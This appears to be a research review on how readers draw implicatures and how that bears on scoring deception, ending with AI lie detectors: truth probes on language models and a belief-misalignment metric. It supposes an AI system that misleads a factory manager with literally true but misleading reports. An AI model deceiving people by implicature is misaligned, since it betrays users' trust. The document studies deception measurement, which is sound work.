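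A slow answer might still reflect caution, since someone who quickly understands "some but not all elephants are mammals" may then spend a while searching for an elephant that isn't a mammal. To address this, Bott, Bailey and Grodner (2012), in *Distinguishing speed from accuracy in scalar implicatures*, made people answer as soon as they heard a signal, which came at various delays after the sentence. Plotting accuracy against time shows when the relevant information first becomes available, separately from how accurate people eventually get. People still took longer to reach the implicature from plain "some" than to understand "only some", which states the same meaning outright.

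However, the delay doesn't appear in every experiment. Bott and colleagues cite an English-language study by Aidan Feeney and others that found no slowdown for pragmatic answers. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Daniel Grodner and others, in which the delay disappeared once the experimenters stopped using number words such as "two" and "three" for the same pictures. So people can draw the inference quickly in some settings.

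De Neys and Schaeken tested this by loading people's memory. Their participants saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds, judged a sentence, and then reproduced the pattern. The easy patterns had three dots in a row, and the hard ones had four scattered dots. People gave an average of 7.89 pragmatic answers out of 10 with the easy patterns and 7.32 with the hard ones, a standardised difference of 0.41. Pragmatic answers also took about 0.7 seconds longer with the hard patterns, while literal answers took the same time with both. People judged the other sentences just as accurately with either pattern, so the load had not simply made them careless.

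The effect is small in practice. The harder memory task changed about one answer in eighteen, and nearly three quarters of answers remained pragmatic. In the table above, load changes the average score by only 0.04. A distracted reader is slightly less likely to draw the false conclusion from "some batches failed", but the difference is too small to justify replacing L1 with L0.

It is also unclear which part of drawing an implicature takes effort. Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures*, found that a memory task interfered with drawing the implicature, which agrees with the Leuven result. *Scalar inferences and cognitive load* extended the test to seven words and found that memory load had an effect only for words that set a lower bound, such as "some" and "might", and not for words such as "low" and "scarce". Janssens and Schaeken (2016), in *‘But’ Implicatures*, asked people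 what conclusion a character would draw from a sentence of the form "p but q", and memory load made no difference. One explanation is that the effort goes into handling a negative thought such as "not all". "Low" suggests "not empty", meaning that something is there, so its implicature adds a positive thought. If this explanation is right, slow answers to "some" are weak evidence about whether people reason about a speaker.

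### What people mean by "false"

Mikhail Kissine and Philippe De Brabanter argued in 2023 that people who reject an underinformative sentence have mostly not drawn the implicature. They showed people a picture of an athlete with twelve green balls, each marking a successful shot, above the sentence "The player scored with some balls". People judged whether the sentence was true, then chose between the paraphrases "some, maybe all" and "some, but not all". Even those who had answered "false" often picked "some, maybe all", so they may have disliked the sentence without ever thinking "not all".

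Bull-Morales and colleagues reanalysed the data. In one of the picture experiments, people picked "some, but not all" 35% of the time after answering "false" and only 4% of the time after answering "true". In another, the figures were 48% and 8%. If rejecting the sentence had nothing to do with the implicature, each pair of figures should be about equal. They also suspect that the picture biased the choice, because "some, but not all" was false of an athlete who never missed. Someone who compared the paraphrases with the picture would avoid that one, whatever they had first understood.

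Their own experiments left out the pictures. People judged sentences about categories, such as the one about elephants, and then chose whether each sentence meant "at least some", "some but not all" or neither. In the third experiment, "some and maybe all" replaced "at least some".

| Answer to the truth question | Paraphrase chosen | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | Some but not all | 74% | 68% | 61% |
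| "False" | At least some / some and maybe all | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| "False" | Neither | 15% | 22% | 20% |
| "True" | Some but not all | 30% | 28% | 18% |
| "True" | At least some / some and maybe all | 50% | 47% | 74% |
| "True" | Neither | 20% | 25% | 8% |

Most "false" answers went with the implicature, so the usual interpretation of these experiments is broadly right. The "true" answers matter more for scoring text. Between 18% and 30% of them came with the paraphrase "some but not all", even though that paraphrase is false of elephants and mammals. Combined with the share of "true" answers, these rates imply that in each experiment about 36% of the choices of "some but not all" came from people who had just called the sentence true. Using the truth question to identify pragmatic readers would therefore have missed more than a third of them.

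Part of this may be because people changed their minds between the two questions, or noticed the implicature only when they saw it written out. The wording of the paraphrase also made a difference. After a "true" answer, the share of literal paraphrases rose from 47% to 74% when "some and maybe all" replaced "at least some". The third experiment also used an online panel instead of students, but Bull-Morales and colleagues attribute much of the change to the wording, since many people may find "at least some" odd.

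The same data can be used to test whether individual readers have a fixed level. Across the three newer experiments, 151 of the 255 participants gave the same answer to at least nine of the ten underinformative sentences, with 108 mostly answering "true" and 43 mostly answering "false". The other 104 gave a mixture, although every sentence had the same form. The Leuven students were more consistent. Their scores out of ten had a standard deviation of nearly 4, close to the largest possible given their average scores. A spread that large can arise only if most people gave nearly all their answers one way. A model that sorts readers into L0 and L1, as Franke and Degen did for their language game, fits the Leuven students fairly well but misdescribes about two fifths of the participants in the newer experiments.

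### One reader, several words

Researchers have studied "some" far more than any other word, but findings about it don't generalize well to other words. Bob van Tiel and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a large set of word pairs in which one word is stronger than the other. They asked people whether a speaker who used the weaker word had implied that the stronger one did not apply. Nearly everyone drew the inference for certain pairs, such as "cheap" and "free", and hardly anyone did for others.

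Basic L1 cannot explain such differences. With equal priors and costs, its calculation for "some" and "all" applies to every pair in which the stronger word entails the weaker one, so the stronger state always gets the same probability. To reproduce the observed pattern, a modeller must argue that readers think of "free" when they see "cheap" but don't think of the stronger word in other pairs, or that readers' priors differ between pairs. Both are plausible, but the modeller then needs data on each pair before scoring a text that contains it.

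Ryan Doran and colleagues (2012) tested whether people count what a sentence implies when judging if it is true, and compared the results across types of expression. *Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) describes the task. People were given a sentence and a fact that contradicted its implicature, such as "I used some of your shampoo" when the speaker had used all of it, and judged whether the sentence was true. They counted the implicature towards the truth of the sentence 53% of the time for number words, as in "I have three cats" from someone who has four, but only 32% of the time for words such as "some" and "most".

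The gap of 21 percentage points between the two rates means that some people treated "three" as L1 would and "some" as L0 would, rather than applying a single reading level to every word. But as with "three batches failed", "exactly" may be part of the literal meaning, in which case we can't infer anything about reasoning levels from the 53%. Franke and colleagues cite experiments that support this, in which pre-school children understood "three" as "exactly three" while still struggling with "some", and adults understood the exact meaning of a number word as fast as they understood "all".

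But readers may draw fewer inferences when the list of alternatives depends on context. They would infer "and none for Nora" from "I bought a present for Laurel" only in a situation where both girls matter. Franke and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Alice Rees and Lewis Bott that found fewer inferences from such context-dependent lists than from "some" or number words. Other studies, mostly with children, found that inferences from these lists were easier than those from "some", or equally hard. Applying a single reference reader to a whole report would therefore overestimate the effect of some omissions and underestimate the effect of others.

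### The question the reader has in mind

One reader may draw an implicature from a sentence when another does not. Noveck and Sperber (2007), in *The why and how of experimental pragmatics*, imagine a couple, Jane and Henry, giving a dinner party. Jane calls out, "Some of the guests have arrived." If Henry had agreed to fetch the dessert as soon as people started to arrive, he learns that it is time to go, and the number of guests at the door doesn't matter. If he is wondering whether to put the fish in the oven, which he should do once everyone is there, he concludes that some guests are still missing.

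Henry may also do something between these two, and go and greet the guests without considering whether everyone has come. He then neither infers "not all" nor keeps "all" in mind as L0 does. The formulas assign a probability to "all have arrived" even if the reader hasn't thought about it.

The factory manager's question matters in the same way. If she asked, "How did the tests go?", she obviously wants to know whether anything passed, and "some batches failed" will probably mislead her. If she asked, "Do I need to call the engineer?" and any failure would require a call, the same answer gives her everything she needs. She might still form a false belief about the other batches later, when she decides what to ship. A scorer who has only the text can't tell which question she asked.

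Noveck and Sperber also point out that "some" can suggest a minimum. In "Most Americans are creationists and some even believe that the Earth is flat", two believers in a flat Earth would be enough to make the second half literally true, but readers will assume that there are many more. A company that wrote "some customers prefer the old design" after hearing from two people out of a million would be exploiting that assumption. In the factory case "some" made the failures seem fewer than they were, but here it makes a tiny group seem large. L1 can detect this if "two customers" is among its alternatives, since a speaker who knew that there were only two could have said so. An experimenter who tests only for the inference from "some" to "not all" would miss it.

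### Testimony, advertisements and headlines

The experiments on elephants are also a weak guide to deception because participants already know that all elephants are mammals, so the sentences can't mislead them. Consider an L1 reader with α = 1 who is 99% sure that all elephants are mammals and gives "some but not all" the remaining 1%. After reading "some elephants are mammals", this reader still gives "all" a probability of 0.98. Such readers may object to the sentence, but their beliefs about elephants hardly change. Experiments in which people have no other source of information are closer to the manager's position.

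Richard Harris, Ross Teske and Martha Ginns ran an early study of this question in *Memory for Pragmatic Implications from Courtroom Testimony* (1975). People listened to a mock witness who stated some facts and only implied others. For example, the witness might say that he rang the burglar alarm, or only that he ran up to it. The listeners then judged whether statements about the events were true, false or impossible to determine. They accepted many of the implied claims as if the witness had asserted them, and warning them not to do this helped little. Harris used a similar method with mock radio commercials in *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (1977), and people again often accepted claims that were only implied.

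For *Deception by Implication* (1988), Raymond Burke and colleagues showed some people advertisements for pain relievers with potentially misleading claims and others control advertisements, then measured what both groups believed about the brands. Claims that suggested more than the facts supported increased false beliefs relative to the controls. A belief-shift score needs this comparison because, without a control group, an experimenter might blame an advertisement for a belief that people already held.

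News articles are a harder test because they often contain the correct information. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), Ullrich Ecker and colleagues gave people articles under headlines that either matched the content or were misleading. The misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred, even though the readers had the whole article. A scorer who combines the literal content of headline and article would expect the article to correct the headline completely.

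Together these studies are strong evidence against judging a text only by whether its statements are true, but much weaker evidence for L1 over L0. As in the story of Sarah and the hammer, L0 can reach the false conclusion too, because people who run up to a burglar alarm usually ring it. An experiment to distinguish the two readers would need a text whose literal content doesn't make the false claim more likely, such as "I bought a present for Laurel", and would have to measure belief in that claim with and without the text.

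Readers might hold implied claims more firmly than stated ones. Reboul suggests that people check what others tell them for inconsistencies but tend to favour conclusions they have drawn themselves. A reader who infers that some batches passed may therefore scrutinise that claim less than if the report had stated it. Reboul also describes a way of misleading that needs no such inference. "Good idea, especially now that John has stopped drinking" presupposes that he used to drink. The hearer, who is judging whether John is a good choice for the job, may accept this without noticing. Reboul offers these as explanations of why misleading works and doesn't measure how often it does. The studies of testimony and advertising show that people accept implied claims, but not that they accept them more readily than stated ones.

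### Asking about truth and asking about belief

The same person can give different answers to a truth question and a belief question. Suppose the manager reads "some batches failed", concludes that others passed, and ships them. Later she sees the full results. Asked then whether the report was true, she may well say yes, but add that it misled her. Participants in the experiment by Doran and colleagues also had the contradicting fact in front of them when they judged the sentence, so the 68% of answers that set aside the implicature of "some" or "most" don't show that 68% of readers would have avoided the false belief.

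Knowing the facts also affects how people interpret "some". Bull-Morales and colleagues included sentences such as "Some elephants are Indian", where "some but not all" is true. People who correctly accepted these sentences chose "some but not all" as the meaning 68% to 81% of the time. For "Some elephants are mammals", the rate over all answers comes to 33% to 48%. Both sentences use the same word, so readers' knowledge presumably raised the rate for the first and lowered it for the second. The rate for managers who don't know the results should fall somewhere between. That range includes the 58% at which the average score for "some batches failed" changes sign, so these experiments can't show whether the sentence misleads readers on average.

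Asking people to explain their reasoning is not a reliable alternative. Bull-Morales and colleagues cite experiments by Emmanuel Trouche and others, in which people chose a conclusion from a sentence such as "None of the apples are organic" and gave their reasons. When the experimenters later swapped participants' answers for different ones, only about half of the participants reported noticing. Someone who can't recognise their own conclusion a little later is unlikely to remember whether they thought of the word "all".

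Reboul follows the philosopher Jennifer Saul in treating "mislead" as a success term, meaning that a speaker has misled someone only if that person ends up with a false belief. A deception score therefore needs to be based on asking "what happened?" of people who have read the text and don't otherwise know the facts. Asking "is this sentence true?" instead measures what people are prepared to hold a writer to, which may matter for assigning blame.

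An experimenter could describe the factory's production line to three groups of people. One group would get no test report, another would read "some batches failed", and the third would read "all batches failed". Everyone would then estimate the chance that every batch failed. The first group's estimates would supply the prior. The third group's would show how much readers take in when a report states the truth plainly, since people may distrust or misremember even a clear statement.

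The result would also depend on how the experimenter averaged the answers. Suppose the prior is 1/3, half of the readers move to 1/2 and the other half move to 1/6. Their average probability is still 1/3, so the sentence would seem to have had no effect, even though it badly misled half of its readers. Scoring each reader first and then averaging gives −0.14, because the logarithm falls more between 1/3 and 1/6 than it rises between 1/3 and 1/2.

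Asking readers about a belief can create part of it. A reader like Henry, who never wondered whether all the guests had come, may work out an answer only because someone asks. It would be safer to first ask for a decision that depends on the belief, such as how many of the twenty batches in the warehouse the reader would ship, and only then mention the possibility that all of them failed.

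## Does deeper reasoning make a reader harder to mislead?

"Some batches failed" misleads L2 more than L1, and L3 more than L2, so deeper reasoning makes these readers easier to mislead. Like L1, L2 and L3 assume that the writer wants to help, and each extra step of reasoning makes them surer that such a writer would have said "all" if every batch had failed. They never consider whether the writer has something to hide, though people usually expect a sophisticated reader to do so.

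### Adding doubt to the listener

A small change to L1 separates suspicion from depth. Suppose the manager thinks that the answer could come from either of two speakers. One is the helpful S1. The other, M, also says only true things, but chooses the ones that make L0 most likely to believe what suits M. If d is the probability that the speaker is M, the listener becomes:

L(s|u) ∝ P(s) · [(1 − d) · S1(u|s) + d · M(u|s)]

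Suppose M wants the manager to think that some batches passed. When every batch failed, M always says "some", because "all" would reveal the truth. If d = 0.5, the manager expects to hear "some" in that state with probability 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 1 = 2/3. After hearing it, she gives "all failed" a probability of (2/3)/(2/3 + 1) = 2/5. Her prior was 1/3, so the answer moves her slightly towards the truth.

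The table gives the score for "some batches failed" at different degrees of doubt, with α = 1 and equal priors. The helpful speaker is S2 for L2 and S3 for L3, with the same choices as before.

| Probability that the speaker is M | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −0.69 | −0.98 |
| 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.42 | −0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.09 |
| 1 | +0.41 | +0.41 | +0.41 |

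Deeper reasoning lowers the reader's score or leaves it unchanged, but more doubt about the writer's intent raises it at every depth. L1 breaks even once she assigns a 25% probability to the writer wanting to mislead her. Even 10% doubt keeps the score from falling below −1.30 however many levels the reader adds, whereas without doubt the score has no lower limit.

A reader who is certain that the writer is M believes exactly what L0 believes, but for a different reason. L0 never considers why the writer chose "some", whereas this reader concludes that M would have chosen it whether all the batches failed or only part of them.

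Suspicion lowers the score when the writer is candid. If only some of the batches failed, the same sentence scores +0.81 with a trusting L1, +0.59 at d = 0.5 and +0.41 when the reader is certain of bad intent.

Doubting the writer's competence, as some of Mayn's listeners did, protects a listener less than doubting the writer's motives. Even a listener who is certain that the writer picks true words at random only gets back to a score of zero.

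### What a suspicious reader can still infer

The suspicious reader doesn't agree with L0 on every text. When Bronston answered the question about his own Swiss accounts with "the company did", the basic L1 stayed at 1/2 if "yes" and "no" were both available. The result changes if the questioner knows that Bronston wants him to believe there was no personal account. If there were no personal account, M would usually say "no" and would mention the company a third of the time at α = 1. If there were one, M couldn't truthfully say "no" and would always mention the company. The suspicious questioner therefore gives a personal account a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4, compared with 1/2 for L0, and the score is +0.41.

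The courts disagreed about how alert a questioner should be. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij, 2009) recounts that Bronston was convicted of perjury, but the US Supreme Court reversed the verdict. It held that the lawyer should have recognised that the answer's implication was only an implication and pressed for a clear reply. The paper adds that the lawyer must have known Bronston had no incentive to admit to an account.

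Suspicion also leaves some ordinary implicatures in place. If the AI system's goal is to make the production line look good and it reports that "most batches passed", the manager should still infer that some failed, because the system would have reported "all" if that were true. This inference depends on whether the stronger statement would have suited the writer. Franke and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who is asked whether he speaks Portuguese and replies, "My wife does." The interviewers will conclude that he can't speak it, though he would rather they didn't. They have no reason to conclude anything about his children, because he has little to gain from mentioning them.

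In Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 model of buyers and sellers, this reasoning can fully reveal a product's quality. The seller may be vague but may not lie. A seller with the best product says so, so a buyer who hears a vaguer claim can rule out the best quality. The seller with the next-best product then has a reason to be specific too, and the same argument applies to each lower quality until vagueness no longer helps any seller.

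*Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* points out that the proof assumes a buyer who can respond by degrees, such as by ordering a little less. If the buyer must instead choose one of a few interpretations, he might assume high quality whatever the seller says, and the seller would then gain nothing from being specific. In the paper's version, the argument holds again if there is a small chance that the buyer takes the words literally, because a vague claim then risks an interpretation the seller doesn't want. Real reports rarely meet these conditions, so a suspicious reader can't count on recovering the whole truth.

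A reader also doesn't need to distrust everything a writer says. In another of their examples, Alice sees the result of a coin toss. Bob wins if he guesses it, and Alice wins if he doesn't, so Bob should ignore what she tells him about the coin. But suppose the judge sometimes declares "share time" instead, and both players win if Bob correctly guesses that it is share time. Then Bob can believe Alice when she announces it. By the same logic, the manager might distrust the system's account of its own mistakes and still believe the date it gives for the test.

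### Levels of strategy

Game theorists have their own way of counting levels of reasoning, which allows for players with opposed interests. *Strategies of Deception* summarises the scheme from the work of Franke, de Jager and van Rooij. A level-0 listener believes what the speaker says without thinking about motives. A level-1 speaker exploits this trust, and a level-2 listener expects the exploitation but doesn't consider that the speaker may be double-bluffing.

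A misleading implicature works only if the listener takes an additional reasoning step, because a listener who takes "some" literally never infers "not all". *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* gives an example. Robert brings home-baked cookies to work, and by the next morning Michael and Tikitu have finished them. Robert asks how many Michael had. Michael, who claims to be on a diet but has crumbs on his face, admits to eating some. Michael wants Robert to believe that he didn't eat them all, whatever the truth is, while Robert wants to know what happened.

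| Player | What the player assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 hearer | "Some" is true | Michael may have eaten some or all |
| Level-1 hearer | The speaker picks a true message at random | Michael ate some but not all |
| Level-2 speaker | The hearer will infer "not all" | Having eaten them all, Michael says "some" |
| Level-3 hearer | The speaker is exploiting that inference | Michael may have eaten some or all |

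The level-1 hearer is the "exhaustive" listener from Franke and Degen's reference games, but this model makes each hearer settle on the single best interpretation, so Michael succeeds completely. The level-3 hearer ends up with the same open question as the level-0 hearer, but only after working out the implicature and then seeing why Michael would want him to believe it.

The important difference from L2 and L3 is the payoff rather than the number of steps. If Michael wanted Robert to know the truth, he would say "all" at every level of reasoning when he had eaten all of them. More steps protect Robert only because the model allows Michael's interests to differ from Robert's.

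### Why deception happens at all

People try to mislead each other by saying "some" when they know that "all" is true, and it often works. These levels make that puzzling, because if both players are perfectly rational and both know that their interests conflict, Robert won't infer "not all" from "some". Michael knows this, so he has no reason to try to mislead Robert that way.

The solution to the puzzle is that somebody's reasoning or knowledge is limited, or that the deceiver at least believes it is. Franke and colleagues think that in most cases the victim doesn't know the speaker has a different aim, and that in others the victim knows but doesn't think through the consequences. *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) discusses several limitations that would resolve the puzzle, including a limited capacity to reason about another person's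 perspective.

Experiments outside language support the idea that people reason a few steps from an obvious starting point. In a game that Ariel Rubinstein and others studied in 1996, one player hides a prize behind one of four doors, labelled A, B, A and A, and another player looks for it. Perfectly rational players would choose each door a quarter of the time, but 40% of hiders and 45% of seekers chose the third door. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri later explained such results by supposing that the B door and the two end doors attract attention first, and that players then reason a step or more away from them. In the cookie model, the starting point is the literal meaning of the words.

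The model also assumes that each player thinks the opponent reasons less deeply. Franke and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people are often overconfident in this way. Without an assumption like this, Michael would have no reason to expect "some" to work.

### Do deceivers expect the implicature to work?

The card game in *Strategies of Deception* tested whether people use implicatures to mislead an opponent. The 103 participants, recruited online, each saw two cards, one with a green border and one with a red. They had to complete the sentence "The green card is the card where..." for a guesser who couldn't see the borders. The experimenters told them the guesser was another person, but it was a computer program.

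Participants chose among three completions: one pointing to the green card, one pointing to the red card and one that didn't help. In control trials with "all" or "none", the completion pointing to the red card was false of the green card. In the other trials, the completions pointing to the green and red cards were each literally true of both, and only an implicature distinguished the cards. For example, if all the objects on the green card were keys but only some of those on the red card were, "some of the objects are keys" was true of both cards but suggested the red one. Number words worked the same way, as did sentences about part of a card, such as "All of the objects in the top row are blue", which suggests that the bottom row is different. Linguists call this last type an ad hoc implicature, because the relevant alternatives come from the situation.

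There were three conditions, which differed in the describer's goal and in how the program behaved during 18 training trials:

| Condition | Participants | Card the describer wanted chosen | Program's choice in training | Average share of winning answers in training | Learned the program's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 39 | Green | The card described | 99% | 39 |
| Unstrategic | 33 | Red | The card described | 52% | 19 |
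| Strategic | 31 | Red | The other card | 64% | 19 |

Against the unstrategic opponent, the best answer was to point to the red card, which meant lying on control trials and using a true sentence with a false implicature on the other trials. Against the strategic opponent, the best answer was to describe the green card accurately and rely on being disbelieved. Therefore, only the unstrategic condition tests whether people mislead with a false implicature.

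Franke and colleagues focused on participants who gave the winning answer in at least half of the training trials. They also excluded seven people who made too many mistakes on obviously true or false sentences in a separate task, which left 70 in the main analysis. Among these 70, the winning answer was the most common in every condition. Participants who failed the training showed no clear pattern.

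People used number words as reliably as "all" and "none". They usually gave fewer winning answers with "some" and ad hoc implicatures, and in the cooperative condition they did worse with ad hoc implicatures than with "some". The differences also depended on whether participants, in a later set of questions, expected their partner to judge sentences such as "Some trouts are fish" true or false. Against the unstrategic opponent, the 25 who mostly expected "false" used false implicatures about as readily as lies, with no reliable difference between any of the sentence types. Against the strategic opponent, they did worse only with ad hoc implicatures. The 45 who mostly expected "true" did worse with "some" and ad hoc implicatures than with number words against both kinds of opponent.

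Participants won more often against the strategic opponent than against the unstrategic one, although the double bluff takes more reasoning. Once they had worked out the double bluff, they only had to describe the green card every time, whereas against the unstrategic opponent they had to resist giving that description on every trial.

### The reader deceivers have in mind

If participants had thought their opponent was an L0 reader, they would have had no reason to prefer one completion over the other in the implicature trials, since both were true of both cards. Their preference for the misleading one shows that they expected the opponent to infer more than the literal meaning. They must have brought this expectation to the game, because the training used only "all" and "none" sentences, and they held it even though they knew the opponent was aware of the conflict.

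Most of the 45 people who expected literal truth judgements still used implicatures in the game. Franke and colleagues think this suggests that truth questions underestimate how readily people allow for implicatures. That agrees with the paraphrase experiments on "some elephants are mammals". In a pilot without a four-second wait before the answer buttons appeared, almost nobody gave the pragmatic answer to the truth questions.

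As in the reference games, a forced choice doesn't show how strongly participants expected the implicature to work. No trial offered both a lie and a false implicature, so the experiment also can't show which one participants prefer.

The selection of participants is a more serious limitation. The study excluded 26 of the 64 people in the two competitive conditions for failing the training. The threshold was also easy to reach by luck, since someone who tossed a coin to choose between the "green" and "red" completions would pass 59% of the time. Franke and colleagues acknowledge that some who failed may have deliberately mixed their answers to hide their strategy. The 25 people with pragmatic truth judgements were spread over three conditions, so finding no difference between lies and implicatures in that group is weak evidence that the two are equally common.

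Other experiments cited in the same paper suggest that deceivers adjust to the reader they expect. Ransom and colleagues had people give visual hints to an opponent. People more often misled opponents they expected to be trusting, and more often gave uninformative hints to those they expected to be suspicious. When Montague and colleagues let the opponent check whether hints were false, people preferred misleading hints to false ones.

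Listeners also become more careful when they know about a conflict. Pryslopska and Dulcinati each found that people were less likely to choose the pragmatic interpretation when the speaker was uncooperative. In Dulcinati's study, people treated both statements and implicatures as false about half the time. But these listeners knew the rules of the game, whereas a manager reading a test report may have no reason to think its writer wants to mislead her.

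### Lies that fit the audience

A deceiver must also consider what the audience already believes. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, modelled this with a sender who predicts which lies the receiver will challenge and a receiver who predicts which lies the sender will tell. Such reasoning converges in cooperative models, but between opponents it can cycle without converging. Their model avoids this by assuming that each player expects opponents' reasoning depths to follow a Poisson distribution and responds to that mixture. They note that researchers usually fit the average depth to human behaviour without separately checking how deeply people reason.

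In their game, a sender draws ten marbles from a box and tells a receiver how many are red. The receiver accepts the report or calls it a lie. If the receiver accepts a report of seven red marbles, the sender earns seven points and the receiver earns three. If the receiver catches a lie, the sender loses five points and the receiver gains five. A receiver who calls a true report a lie loses five points.

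The first experiment had 212 participants, who alternated between sender and receiver against a program they believed was a person. Senders lied more often when the draw was bad for them, and when they lied, they reported more red marbles if the box contained more red ones. Receivers allowed for the sender's interests. When half the marbles in the box were red, receivers were most likely to accept a report of 3.6 red marbles if senders earned points for red, and 6.6 if senders earned points for blue.

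Part of that difference of three marbles comes from the scoring rule rather than from suspicion. When senders earn points for red, a receiver who accepts a report of three red marbles gets seven points, while catching a lie would bring only five. Accepting is therefore better even if the receiver is sure the report is false. Calling a lie can earn more than accepting only for reports of more than five red marbles, so the accepted reports don't directly measure what receivers believed.

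In the second experiment, with 258 participants, the receiver saw only part of the box through a window, while the sender saw the whole box and knew what the receiver could see. The size of the lies depended much more on what the receiver saw than on what the sender saw (effect sizes of 0.119 and 0.003). A sender who knew that the box was mostly blue would still report many red marbles to a receiver who saw mostly red ones.

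The senders reported false numbers rather than misleading truths, so the experiment doesn't test implicatures. It is relevant to the prior in the belief-shift score, though. If deceivers fit their claims to what a particular audience will find plausible, a score that uses an average reader's prior may miss a text written for a different audience. Senders also judged the receiver's beliefs imperfectly, because their own knowledge of the whole box slightly influenced their estimates.

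### Is partial awareness worse than none?

Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, argues that readers who notice a little about a speaker's intentions can be more vulnerable than those who notice nothing. The evidence comes from the Bounded Pragmatic Listener, an RSA model that limits readers' reasoning depth (k), how much of their prior they keep, and how many similar claims they recall. Madhyastha, who calls the paper work in progress, tests simulated readers on 5,000 political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

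The error is the distance between the reader's probability that a claim is true and the fact-check label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Simulated reader | Error on 4,573 direct claims | Error on 427 attributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| k = 1 | 0.408 | 0.510 |
| k = 2 | 0.440 | 0.340 |

According to Madhyastha, when a text attributes a claim with a phrase such as "Senator X claims", the k = 0 reader ignores the attribution and judges the bare claim. The k = 1 reader notices that a senator made the claim and treats this as weak evidence that it is true. The k = 2 reader also asks why the senator would say so and infers deception. Madhyastha concludes that teaching people to notice attribution without teaching them to evaluate intent may make them easier to deceive.

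On this explanation, the k = 2 reader does better because it is suspicious of the speaker, not because it reasons further about a helpful one. The three errors are therefore consistent with the calculations for "some batches failed", where L2 does worse than L1 unless it doubts the writer. But the paper doesn't test the explanation directly. It introduces honest and deceptive speaker types in a version that uses a language model, and Madhyastha ran that version on only 50 statements.

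The model limits a reader's effective depth to the number of nested attributions plus one. Direct claims have no attributions, so the k = 1 and k = 2 readers should reason to the same depth about them, but their errors on those claims differ. Sampling noise or another setting must have contributed, and the paper doesn't give the other settings of these three readers. The same factor could have affected the errors on attributed claims.

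The error measure also rewards confident guesses. A reader who answered 0.5 every time would have an error of 0.500, slightly better than the k = 1 reader. If two thirds of the attributed claims were false, a reader with no insight into speakers would beat the k = 2 reader by giving every one of those claims a probability of zero, for an error of 0.33.

The labels don't identify misleading truths either. Madhyastha counts "half-true" statements as true, so a reader who fully believes one gets a perfect score even if the statement leaves out something important. Madhyastha also predicts that k = 2 readers will be more vulnerable to claims about what "everyone knows", but the results by depth don't separate out those claims.

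We can therefore conclude little about human readers from these results. But partial awareness is worse than none in the factory calculation, where a trusting L1 does worse than both L0 and an L1 who is certain that the writer wants to mislead. An experimenter could test this on people by teaching one group to notice what a writer could have said, teaching a second group to do that and also ask what the writer stands to gain, and giving a third group no training. If the calculation describes real readers, the first group would ship the most batches after reading "some batches failed".

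## Which reader do current measures of AI deception assume?

Few measures of AI deception name a reader, but every measure assumes one, because scoring requires deciding which answers count as misleading. The reader may be a formula, a statistical model or a language model that researchers prompt for a judgment. "Some batches failed" is a useful test of which reader a measure assumes, since only an L1 reader, not an L0 reader, would count it as misleading.

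### Lie detectors

One approach applies a truth probe to the model that wrote the text. The probe is a classifier that predicts whether a sentence is false from the model's internal activity as it processes the sentence. If the probe classifies the model's own answer as false, it has caught a lie. A perfect probe would flag nearly the same sentences as L0 does when it scores the full state. But the probe tracks what the model takes to be true, so it would not flag an honest mistake, whereas L0 would. Neither would flag "Some batches failed", because it is literally true.

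Berger measured how closely real probes keep to this standard. To build each probe, Berger trained a small classifier on each attention head (a part of the network that carries information between words) and combined the ten most informative heads. The training data were 6,217 short statements, about half of them altered to make them false. Berger then tested the probes on the honest, false and misleading answers to the same 97 questions as before, such as the one about the hippopotamus's diet. A second version of each probe was trained and tested on statements presented as replies to questions.

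| Model | Input to the probe | Lies flagged | Misleading non-falsehoods flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Bare statement | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Question and reply | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral | Bare statement | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Question and reply | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma | Bare statement | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Question and reply | 80% | 64% | 5% |

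A strict literal listener (L0) would flag none of the misleading answers. The probes for bare statements flagged about half of them, but they also flagged many honest answers, and the gap between the two rates is only about 30 percentage points in each model. Some of the misleading answers come close to a falsehood, such as the answer that the manta ray "appears to fly" through its surroundings.

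With the question included, the probes caught more of the misleading answers and raised fewer false alarms. Berger suggests that they may have picked up something about the purpose of an answer as well as its truth. However, the training and the test both changed, so the results don't show which change helped. The training labels were still only "true" and "false", and every statement was paired with a question it could answer. The training set therefore contained nothing like a reply about African predators to a question about hippos, and the probe may have reacted to that reply's irrelevance. Detecting irrelevance would help catch evasive answers, but not "some batches failed", which directly answers the manager's question. Mistral's result should also be treated with caution, because its dialogue probe classified only 61% of ordinary test statements correctly.

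These detection rates depend on Berger's own judgement of which answers mislead, without any test on readers. The implied reader therefore expects answers to be relevant, while the probe's training assumes only that sentences are true or false.

Berger also proposes probing for what a model represents its conversation partner as believing. Such a probe would include an explicit reader, but only as the writing model represents that reader. If an AI system treated the manager as an L0 reader, the probe would detect no false belief in the system's representation of her after she read "some batches failed", even if she went on to ship the whole production run. The proposal is better suited to detecting an intention to mislead than to measuring whether anyone was misled.

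### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, put the listener's beliefs into the score. They call it belief misalignment:

misalignment = (1/n) · (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖)

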